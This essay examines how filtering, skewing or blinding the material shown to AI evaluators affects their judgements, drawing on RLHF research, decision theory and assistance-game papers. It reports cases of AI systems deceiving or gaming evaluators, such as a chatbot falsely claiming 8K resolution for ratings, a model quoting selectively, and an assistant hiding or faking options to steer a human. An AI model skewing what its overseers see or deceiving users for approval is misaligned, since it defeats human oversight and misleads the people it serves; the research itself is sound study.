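# Filtering and skewing what evaluators of AI behaviour are shown

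## What evaluators of AI behaviour are shown

An evaluator of AI behaviour is any person or program whose judgement developers use to train, test or approve an AI system. Most evaluators now work on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, and most of their judgements are small, such as that one answer is better than another or that a sentence is false. No evaluator sees everything the system did or everything that followed from it. Someone decides what the evaluator sees, sometimes without thinking about it, sometimes because of a budget and sometimes on purpose. When the choice is deliberate, an evaluator might even judge better after seeing less, or after seeing true material selected for a purpose. Whether that happens, and whether anyone may arrange it, depends first on how the evaluator's judgement comes to affect the system.

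### From a judgement to a trained system

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce what raters prefer, raters being human evaluators who score or compare outputs, usually for pay. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. The recipe starts with a language model that has already learned from examples to answer questions rather than just continue the text, as a raw model would.

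A developer gives a model a prompt and collects two outputs. A rater reads both and marks the better one, often on a scale. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that they reduced each mark to "A" or "B" before training on it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, let raters add various annotations but trained only on the final rating of better, worse or equal. Information is therefore lost after the judgement as well as before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as simple, but notes that it doesn't capture how strongly the rater preferred one answer.

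Raters cannot score every output that training produces. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, r. They adjust it until its numbers predict the raters' choices by this rule:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two outputs have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either. If A scores one point higher, they should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent. In the last step, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers usually lower the score by a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want and training can optimise for its scores too strongly.

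*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) models the feedback step as y = f(H, x, ε), where the feedback y depends on the human H, the example x and random noise ε. The paper presents this as a simplification, and one thing it leaves out is that the rater may see only part of the example. If s(x) is the part the rater sees, the step becomes y = f(H, s(x), ε). Two outputs that look the same to the rater then get the same feedback on average, however much they differ in ways the rater can't see, and hiring more raters will not distinguish them.

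AI models called graders now do some of this work in place of human raters, scoring outputs during training. A grader may compare outputs using written principles, or score a single answer against a checklist for that prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. In mathematics and programming, developers can often train without human or AI judgement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes training on whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. A monitor is a person or program that looks for misbehaviour but whose findings are not used as reward. An overseer is the person or body responsible for approving, correcting or stopping the system. An overseer usually reads other evaluators' reports, so every earlier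 choice about what to show those evaluators also affects what the overseer learns.

### What the screen can contain

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which raters checked single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They could label each sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. Some raters had only a search engine. Others also had an AI assistant that split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence figure. The assistant's output was in labelled parts, so the researchers could show some and hide others.

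Suppose the sentence is "Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering radium." This is slightly false, because the 1903 prize honoured research on radiation. Her second prize, in chemistry in 1911, recognised the discovery of radium.

| Part of the input | In the Curie case | Why evaluators often lack it |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The sentence and the answer around it | Cost: long outputs take long to read |
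| Tool logs | The searches the model ran while writing | Cost, or nobody kept them |
| Chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before answering) | How the model got from "1903" to "radium" | Design: some developers fear that grading it would teach the model to dress it up |
| Later consequences | A pupil repeats the error in an exam | They have not happened yet |
| The model's identity | Gemini or a competitor | Design: a name can sway the verdict |
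| An AI assistant's advice | Quotations, reasoning, verdict, confidence | Design: raters may follow it when it is wrong |
| Written guidelines | What counts as "unsupported" | Accident: nobody foresaw the case |

Accidental gaps are easy to overlook because nobody chose them. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand trained on human feedback to grasp an object. The raters saw only two-dimensional renderings of the scene and could not tell whether the hand was near the object or merely in front of it, so the hand learned to move in front of the object instead of grasping it. Partial observability is the general term for cases where an evaluator sees only part of what a system did or caused. Casper and colleagues add that a lack of time or attention can have the same effect even when all the facts are nominally available.

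Such shortages are routine. Unassisted raters in the first wave of the DeepMind experiment got through about 25 sentences an hour, and Lambert's example of a smaller contract for preference data is roughly $500,000. One response is to give raters the evidence. Nakano and colleagues had their model collect references as it browsed, so that raters could assess facts without doing independent research. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, went further with GopherCite, a DeepMind system that attaches a verbatim quotation to its answer so that raters need not read the rest of the page. Their guidelines told raters to call an answer supported only if the evidence shown was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Raters had to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false, but could not mark it supported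 just because they knew from elsewhere that it was true.

These arrangements save a great deal of work, but they also let the model being judged choose the evidence. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

### Filtering, skewing and blinding

Filtering means showing an evaluator only part of the available material, chosen by a rule that does not depend on which verdict the material favours. In the Curie case, the interface might show every rater the search results and quotations for every sentence and hide the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence. It would do this whether the assistant judged the sentence true or false. Jain and colleagues tested this filter, among others.

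Skewing means selecting or arranging true information to favour a particular verdict. For example, an assistant might find three accurate passages: Curie won the physics prize in 1903, she and her husband discovered radium in 1898, and the Nobel committee cited radium in 1911. If the rater sees only the first two, the false claim that Curie won the 1903 prize for discovering radium looks well supported, even though both passages are true. This can happen without any human intending it, because a model rewarded for answers that look supported is already pushed in that direction.

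Blinding is filtering that hides a fact irrelevant to the judgement. An evaluator checking the Curie sentence against what the Nobel committee honoured doesn't need to know whether Gemini or a competitor wrote it, so the model's name can be hidden. Model graders need blinding at least as much as human ones, since Lambert reports that language models tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models.

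Hiding the source of an answer from evaluators is difficult, and can also remove information they need. When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, they removed the model's citations, because Reddit answers rarely have any and citations would have identified the model's answers. This also removed the best means of checking the facts. The evaluators were still only partly blind, because the Reddit answers differed in style. They were newly hired contractors working from minimal instructions, and they preferred the model's answers 69 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues put more trust in a different comparison, against answers by people who used the same browser and cited sources in the same way. In that comparison, evaluators preferred the model's answers 56 per cent of the time.

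Lying differs from these because it shows the evaluator something false, such as an invented quotation saying that the 1903 prize was for radium. Designers can largely prevent invented quotations. GopherCite's software forces its quotations to match the source word for word, and the DeepMind interface guaranteed that quoted text came from the web page while warning that it might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. Such a guarantee doesn't stop a model from quoting selectively.

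Changing the order of the passages withholds nothing, since the rater still gets all three Curie passages, with the one about 1911 first or last. If the order is random, it favours no verdict in the long run. If someone puts that passage last because it counts against the sentence, that is skewing by arrangement. Position matters to a tired reader, and Lambert lists the outsized effect of an answer's opening words among the known biases of preference data.

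Training can change how raters judge without changing what they are shown. A trainer might teach the Curie rater to treat "won the prize" and "for discovering radium" as separate claims. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested training and changes to the display separately. Their subjects compared short stretches of driving in a simple game that deducted a point for each move and awarded a point for each coin and fifty for reaching the goal. Subjects could judge a stretch by the points it collected or by how far the driver strayed from the best possible play, and the two methods sometimes gave different results. Displaying the relevant figure beside each stretch brought subjects' choices close to whichever method the researchers wanted, and so did training subjects in that method. In a follow-up where subjects had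 to apply the method to a new task, the effect of training disappeared for one of the methods, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question worked only in some settings.

Showing the same statistic for every pair is not skewing, because it favours neither stretch in advance, but it does change what raters count as better. This is a limit in the definition of filtering, since a rule that is neutral between verdicts can still favour some criteria over others. A rule can also favour one verdict without naming it. Suppose the DeepMind interface displayed the assistant's verdict only when confidence exceeded 90 per cent. If the assistant happened to be more confident about true sentences than about false ones, raters would mostly see the word "accurate". The designer could not detect this by reading the rule, but could do so with a full-information check, in which raters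 judge a sample of cases again with nothing withheld and the designer compares the results.

### Three standards for an improvement

People who call a filter an improvement may mean that it makes judgements more accurate, that it leads to a better trained system, or that those affected could accept it. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of ratings that matched "golden" labels from high-quality human raters. This is a reasonable measure for factual sentences, but the golden labels are also human judgements, and the measure doesn't cover the other two kinds of improvement.

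A more accurate reward model does not always train a better system. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks two outputs correctly, while training also depends on how far apart it scores them. If the outputs a language model is likely to write all receive nearly the same score, each update changes the model very little, even when the ranking is correct. Rescaling the scores does not fix this if the reward model gives widely spaced scores only to outputs the language model never writes. The paper proves that the time needed for a given gain grows at least with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. It also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with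 a very inaccurate one. The second proof covers only simplified models in which every possible output has its own adjustable parameter, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters are consistent with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the system trained on it. A filter that left a grader's rankings correct but its scores close together could therefore pass an accuracy test and still slow down learning.

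Training also changes the outputs that evaluators have to judge. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers who could not see the full specifications of three products. It scored each customer's actual outcome as zero if they bought nothing, minus one if the purchase lacked a required feature, and otherwise by how close the price came to that of the cheapest suitable option. When the evaluator, a language model, gave its rating straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the outcome score fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Checking the evaluator's accuracy only at the start of training would have badly underestimated how misleading its ratings became.

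Liang and colleagues' remedy is another case in which ratings can be inaccurate but still good for training. They showed the evaluator a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating, and satisfaction and real results then rose together. The simulation can be wrong about a particular customer, so an individual rating may be mistaken. But the simulation's errors do not depend on what the chatbot said, and training does not teach the chatbot to produce them.

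Filtering what evaluators see can be unacceptable even when the labels are accurate and training goes well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators adjusted their answers, and sometimes overrode their own judgement, once they believed that a system would learn from them. A company that wanted its raters' own opinion of the Curie sentence could therefore decide not to tell them how the labels will be used. The labels might well become more accurate and the chatbot more truthful, but a rater who would have refused to help train a commercial chatbot would still have reason to complain.

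## Why extra information should never hurt a judge, and when it does

Decision theorists can prove that a judge who reasons correctly never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing, roughly because she can look and then do what she would have done anyway. The proof applies to anyone who must choose on uncertain evidence, including raters, graders and overseers. Hiding material from these evaluators to make them more accurate therefore looks like a mistake, and anyone who defends doing so has to show that one of the proof's assumptions fails for the evaluators concerned.

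### Good's theorem

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts his example of a horse called Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact plus many others. Each probability can be correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that someone who makes a costless observation and then picks the best bet has an expected payoff at least as high as someone who bets straight away. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had all reached similar results before him.

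Suppose an AI model's answer is correct with probability 0.6, and a judge must accept or reject it. Without further information, she should accept it, and she will be right 60 per cent of the time. Now suppose a critic, either a person or a program, reports "correct" or "flawed" and is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the answer is flawed. Out of 100 answers, 60 are correct, and the critic passes 48 of these and objects to 12. The other 40 are flawed, and the critic objects to 32 and passes 8. A judge who follows the critic judges 48 + 32 = 80 of the 100 answers correctly.

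Without the critic, she has to treat all 100 answers alike. Accepting them all gets 60 right and rejecting them all gets 40. With the critic, she can choose separately for the 56 answers it passed and the 44 it objected to. Choosing separately can't be worse, because she may still make the same choice for both groups, and accepting everything still gets 48 + 12 = 60. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the possible reports and the A's are the available acts, the general result is:

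Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ given Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ given Eₖ)

EU stands for expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes the left side as an average of maxima and the right side as the maximum of an average. The right side can never be larger than the left. The two sides are equal if the judge would do the same thing whatever the report contained, in which case the report neither helps nor harms her.

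This guarantee holds only on average. The critic still misleads the judge about 20 answers in 100, including 12 correct ones that she would have accepted on her own.

In the early 1950s another statistician, David Blackwell, worked out how to compare two sources of information. One source is less informative than another if someone who didn't know the truth could produce its reports by scrambling the other's. For example, anyone could take the 80 per cent critic's reports, reverse five in every twelve at random, and get a critic that is right 55 per cent of the time. Blackwell proved that every ideal judge, whatever her stakes, does at least as well with the unscrambled source. He also proved the converse, that if every ideal judge does at least as well with one source as with another, the second must be a scrambled version of the first. Most pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, because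 different judges would prefer different sources. A judge who mainly fears accepting flawed answers may prefer a critic that catches every flaw but objects to many sound answers, while a judge who mainly fears rejecting good work may prefer one that never objects wrongly but misses many flaws.

A filter that works only from the material it is given can't add information to that material, so an ideal judge can never expect to do better with the filtered version than with the original. This result doesn't cover a person or program that uses extra knowledge to decide what to hide.

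### What the proof assumes

Good's argument assumes that observation takes no time, but reading does. Unassisted raters in the DeepMind experiment got through about 25 sentences an hour, and a critique that added one minute to each sentence would have cut that to about 18. A developer might reasonably prefer more ratings to better ones, and so show less even to a judge with no faults.

The proof also assumes that looking at the information changes nothing except the judge's beliefs. Schwarz gives several counterexamples. In one, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense, and can find out who the villain is before choosing. That information is free and true, but it spoils the novel. In another, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes someone would pick if they had no evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. An onlooker then offers the chooser a note naming the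 box with the dollar, and the note is 90 per cent likely to be right. The chooser would get the dollar for certain by ignoring the note, but following it has an expected payoff of 90 cents. (Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, in which an act's value depends on what it would bring about.) The psychologist placed the dollar to suit an uninformed chooser, and becoming informed upsets that arrangement. Something comparable happens when training adapts a system to what its evaluators can see.

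The judge must also update her beliefs correctly, though her evidence can be uncertain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to judges who learn only that something has become more or less probable. A judge who gives a fact too much weight is not updating correctly, and preventing this error is a common reason for hiding facts from people. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, discusses an apparent conflict between the rule that beliefs should rest on all one's evidence and anti-discrimination demands about information such as an applicant's sex. A selector who greatly overrates a weak statistical link between sex and performance may choose better without that information. The demand to hide it may also rest on fairness, and would then apply even if every selector reasoned perfectly.

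Finally, the judge must know how reliable the source is. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, point out that Blackwell's analysis applies to people who know the information structure, which here means how often the critic reports each verdict when the answer is correct and when it is flawed. Suppose the critic is right only 55 per cent of the time, but the judge believes it is right 80 per cent of the time. Given that belief, she is right to follow the critic, but her accuracy falls to 55 per cent, from the 60 per cent she would have had without it. She can't detect this loss from the theorem, because it values information using her own probabilities, which lead her to expect a gain of 20 points.

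| How often the critic is right | What the judge believes | What she does | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | Accepts everything | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | Follows the critic | 80% |
| 55% | 80% | Follows the critic | 55% |
| 55% | 55% | Accepts everything | 60% |

A judge who knows the true figure ignores the weak critic, because the critic's objection raises the probability of a flaw only from 40 to about 45 per cent, and accepting is still the better choice.

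### Disclosing reliability instead of withholding

A designer who learns that the critic is right only 55 per cent of the time can switch it off or print that figure next to its verdicts. Switching it off returns the judge to 60 per cent accuracy, and so does printing the figure if she believes it and uses it properly. Printing the figure works better when cases vary. On a set of answers where half are flawed, the same critic would raise an informed judge's accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent, and switching it off would lose those five points.

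Suppose the critic is right 80 per cent of the time on half the topics and 55 per cent on the rest, and the judge knows only the average, 67.5 per cent. She follows it everywhere and is right 67.5 per cent of the time. If the designer labels the topics, she follows the critic on the first half and ignores it on the second, where she is right 60 per cent of the time on her own. That raises her overall accuracy to 70 per cent. The designer could get the same result by hiding the critic's reports on its weak topics, but would have to know which topics those are, and could simply tell the judge.

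In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested full disclosure on people paid to classify statements as true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true, meaning that about 70 per cent of the statements given a probability of 70 per cent were true. When people had to make every decision, they were significantly more accurate with these probabilities than without them. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, did about as well as the exact number. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this effect was too small to cancel the benefit.

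People still made far from ideal use of the AI's probabilities. When the AI was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had copied it. Once the researchers let the AI decide those cases alone, showing its probabilities to people in the remaining cases made almost no difference. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) in which giving people only a recommendation worked better than full disclosure. In that setting, the AI already had all the information the human had.

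A judge who knows how reliable her sources are can still go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a judge who knows exactly how reliable she and the AI each are, but treats their opinions as independent when both rest partly on the same facts. In their example, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the sick and 1 per cent of the healthy. One flag means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, while two independent flags mean 83 per cent. If the AI had only repeated the doctor's reading of the same scan, the chance would still be 6.5 per cent, but a doctor who took the flags as independent would believe it was 83 per cent.

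The general result, which holds for squared error and some other common measures of loss, is:

actual gain from the AI = value of its new information − penalty for misusing it

The first term, the value, is the most an ideal reasoner could gain by adding the AI's opinion to what she already knows. The second, the penalty, measures how far the judge's actual decisions fall short of the ideal ones. Good's theorem covers the case where the penalty is zero. If the penalty is larger than the value, the judge would have done better alone, even though the AI's opinion contained information.

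Amin and colleagues model a judge estimating an unknown quantity. They write λ for the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, and measure the quality of evidence by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Their formulas imply that the AI worsens the estimate of a judge who double-counts the shared evidence exactly when the precision of the AI's evidence is below (2λ − 1) times the precision of everything she already knew. If she already has less than half of the AI's evidence, this threshold is negative and the AI always helps. If she already has 80 per cent of it, the AI makes her estimate worse unless its evidence has at least 0.6 times the precision of what she already knew.

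Raters with AI assistants could easily count the same evidence twice. A rater checking whether Marie Curie won the 1903 prize for discovering radium may find a web page that supports the claim, and then see an assistant's verdict of "accurate" that rests on the same page. She couldn't learn from a label giving the assistant's overall accuracy that she has only one piece of evidence, but she might from a label naming the page. The assistant could be harmless or useful to a novice who hadn't found the page, so a rule for hiding it would have to depend on what each rater already knows.

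### Why a fully aligned assistant might withhold

Critics and assistants may also choose what to reveal. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI assistant with exactly the same goals as a human would ever have reason to obstruct her view. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the preferences that determine it. The paper's games are also partially observable, and each player's actions can affect both the world and what the other player sees.

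Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff, but gave the human a more informative observation in Blackwell's sense. The requirement of equal effects matters because an assistant that skips a report to put out a fire is not obstructing anyone.

Often the assistant has no reason to interfere. In one example it tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log she should do nothing, for a payoff of 0. With a log she runs the experiment only after a success, for an average payoff of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log exposes its failures.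 The paper proves that an assistant never needs to interfere if the human sees everything it sees.

An assistant with private information may have to interfere with what a human sees to pass that information on. Suppose the human asks for a list of ten versions of a software package. The list shows which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software, and all it can do is delete entries. Its best option is to delete the versions that won't work, so that she picks one that will. This skews what she sees, but to her benefit. The assistant wouldn't need to do this if it could tell her what it knows. Emmons and colleagues think the problem will persist in practice, because messages take time to read and the human may misunderstand them.

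Interference can also reveal the human's preferences. In another example, she chooses between two computers, and the assistant will later choose one for her when much more is at stake. It needs to know whether she prefers machines built around graphics processors, but both machines on offer are the ordinary kind, so it makes one look like a graphics machine and watches what she picks. This is lying rather than skewing. The assistant doesn't need to lie if she can state her preferences and it can send her messages in return. In theory she could also signal her preference by a code, picking the first machine if she likes graphics processors and the second if she doesn't, but the researchers consider this implausible because she would have to ignore which machine she actually wants.

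The remaining incentive comes from human error and is the closest to the usual argument for filtering. The paper uses the Boltzmann model, in which people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. For two options, this is the formula reward models use to predict raters' choices. The human must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She would learn which setting is better and by how much from a long manual page, but only which is better from a short summary.

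With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9 per cent of the time when the options differ by 7, but only 73 per cent when they differ by 1, and her average payoff falls to 3.86. The assistant should therefore show her the summary, even though it has no private information.

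The gain is less than 2 per cent, and it depends on the model of error. Emmons and colleagues attribute it to people being more likely to misread a long manual, but their calculation includes no misreading. In the calculation, the human fully understands both pages but chooses less carefully when she knows that little is at stake. The result reverses if her choices are much noisier: with a tenth of the sensitivity to the difference in value, the same formulas give about 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any set of options, a person close enough to choosing at random does at least as well with the extra information. Hiding it helps a fairly reliable person if it concerns only how much better the best option is, but a reliable enough person should see it if it could change which option is best.

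The researchers also simulated a game in which a human picks one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers, one visible to the human and the other sometimes visible to the assistant. The assistant could hide products from the human. When it had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was worth hiding, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the human knew about it. If the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which in effect made the decision for her. None of this involved real people, and the researchers say their models of human choice still need testing on human subjects.

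### Knowing the rule behind the selection

The software list seems to contradict Good's theorem, since the human does better with a shorter list. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by comparing whole policies, where a policy is the assistant's complete plan for what to do given what it has seen. Deleting a version, taken as a single act, removes information. But if the human knows that the assistant deletes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns from the short list which versions will work. She could not learn this from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere with what the human sees.

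Like Good's, the proof relies on the freedom to ignore information. If a best pair of policies includes an assistant that obscures something, we can replace it with a more informative assistant that has the same effects on the world. The human can then scramble the extra information herself and act as she did before. The payoff is unchanged, so the obscuring was unnecessary. This restores the classical result for two cooperating players, provided that the human plays optimally. A human who always picks her immediate favourite, or who makes Boltzmann errors, may still give the assistant a reason to interfere at the level of policies.

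The same selection of evidence can inform or mislead evaluators, depending on what they know about how it was chosen. If a rater sees three passages that count against an answer and knows that an assistant searched for the strongest objections, she can reasonably conclude that it found nothing worse. If she thinks the passages are a random sample of the evidence, she will judge the answer too harshly.

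### Slanting evidence to cancel a bias

If evaluators are biased in one direction, a designer could slant the evidence in the other so that they reach the same judgement as an unbiased judge. For example, a rater might be so impressed by fluent writing that she always doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If the full evidence gives an answer a 45 per cent chance of being correct, she puts it at 62 per cent and accepts it. But if the designer leaves out a true passage that supports the answer, chosen so that its absence halves her odds, she arrives at 45 per cent and rejects the answer, as she should.

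Errors can cancel out. Amin and colleagues cite Levy and Razin (2015), who show that voters who double-count correlated evidence can make better decisions as a group, because double-counting leads them to put more weight on evidence and less on their existing preferences. That offset arises without anyone designing it, but a designer who wants to produce one deliberately needs to know what the bias is.

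Even the direction of a bias is hard to establish. Participants in the fact-checking experiment gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, whereas Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) found in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* that showing people an AI's reasoning made them trust it too much. The cause is also disputed. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the under-reaction almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, but in earlier work, two of them and their co-authors put it down to a lack of confidence in the AI. If the newer explanation is right, those participants weren't underrating the AI, so exaggerating its reliability to them would have targeted the wrong error.

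A designer doesn't need to know the exact size of the bias. Suppose that raters' biases are measured on the scale of log odds, where doubling the odds always counts as the same distance. If a slant shifts everyone by an amount c against the bias, the average squared error that remains is:

(spread of biases between raters) + (average bias − c)²

The first term is the variance of the biases. The slant reduces the second term if it is in the right direction and less than twice the average bias, which leaves a fair margin for error.

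But using the same slant for every rater cannot change the first term, and raters do differ. Any rater whose bias is less than half the size of the slant ends up further from the truth than before. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, a rater with no bias who sees the slanted evidence will put that chance at 43 per cent and reject the answer. If half the raters double the odds and the other half halve them, the average bias is zero and any slant increases the total error. A designer could measure each rater's bias and slant the evidence to offset it, but this would need many cases with known answers for each rater.

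The designer could also use those known answers to correct the ratings afterwards. If raters report probabilities and are known to double the odds, a program can halve the odds in every report without hiding anything. This works less well if raters only accept or reject, because their ratings don't show which of the accepted answers were borderline. Skewing has some advantage in that case, though asking raters for a probability would be simpler.

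The argument for an offset also assumes that raters won't learn to discount the slant. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs calibrated even when it interferes with her observations. The interference leaves her less certain, but not systematically wrong. She doesn't need to know the exact policy, only to have well-calibrated beliefs about which policies are likely. If the rater in the example learns that the display halves the odds, she can double them again, returning her estimate to 62 per cent. If the designer then stops slanting the evidence and she keeps correcting for it, her estimate rises to 77 per cent, further from the truth than her original estimate.

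Real raters may not correct so precisely. The proof assumes a human who reasons perfectly from what she knows, and a rater like that wouldn't have had the original bias. People who fail to notice that two sources overlap might also fail to notice that someone has selected the evidence. Amin and colleagues cite a result by Levy and others (2022) that a persuader can fully exploit the failure to notice overlap to manipulate beliefs. A slant meant to correct such raters' bias could therefore keep working for a long time, but so could one introduced by a company that wanted its own model to score well.

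## Ideal deliberation as the standard for evaluators' judgements

A slant corrects a rater's bias only if it brings her closer to the judgement she should have made. For the sentence about Marie Curie, the Nobel committee's own wording settles what that judgement is. But developers also ask raters which of two replies to a bereaved user is kinder, or whether an answer about abortion treats both sides fairly, and no record exists to check those verdicts against. Philosophers have long proposed that the right judgement in such cases is the one a person would reach under ideal conditions, such as knowing all the facts and making no errors. This standard, ideal deliberation, can be used to defend a filter that brings verdicts closer to the ideal one, even though the standard seems at first to require that evaluators see everything.

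### Who judges, and under what conditions

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly. The observer has no stake in the outcome, has no attachment to particular people, and judges similar cases the same way, but is otherwise a normal human being.

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton kept the full information but replaced the single observer with an idealised version of each person. In 1979, Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind when they could affect the desire, while nobody praises, scolds or persuades her. In an example of Brandt's that Velleman (1988) recounts in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a Harvard professor with an offer from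 Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after going through this process. In 1986, Railton defined a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. Loeb (1995) writes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that part of the appeal is that a person's good stays connected to what motivates her, since otherwise she might reasonably ask why she should take any interest in it.

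The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas idealised a conversation instead of a person. For him, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion where anyone may take part, question any claim or introduce a new one, and nobody is under pressure. The participants can have ordinary knowledge, so long as they are persuaded only by the better argument. A rater who has seen every document but fears losing her contract if she disagrees with her employer's guidelines falls far short of this standard.

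Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version specifically for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that a superintelligent system should try to do what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". He included the last condition because someone who had made all her decisions alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what she wants. The system should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's plainer version, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people would know everything the AI knew, have considered all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

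In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, although Fred sincerely chose it.

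He describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable, for example because Fred might become any of several different people. "Muddle" means Fred contradicts himself, as when he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would agree about the diamond immediately, but he might need years of education to accept another conclusion and might never understand a third.

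### An ideal procedure that hides information

The American political philosopher John Rawls also described an ideal procedure, but his deliberately withholds information. He asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, the veil hides from them their own and everyone else's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education and psychological dispositions. Rawls let them keep general knowledge of economics and psychology.

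Firth's observer and Rawls's parties are impartial for different reasons. Firth stipulates that the observer has no stake in the outcome, so knowing who gains doesn't bias the observer. Rawls's parties each want the best for themselves, but they choose impartially because they can't tell which principle would favour them. Rawls's method is easier to copy in a procedure for real people, because it is easier to hide a fact from someone than to stop her caring about it.

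The veil is a kind of blinding, provided that people's own circumstances are irrelevant to justice. Some of Rawls's critics deny this. Murphy (1999) cites Michael Sandel's complaint that the parties are too abstract, cut off from the particular contexts that make decisions possible, and Ronald Dworkin's question of whether the choices of imaginary people can bind real ones. The veil also doesn't determine what people will choose. Rawls predicted that they would protect whoever ended up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise total welfare.

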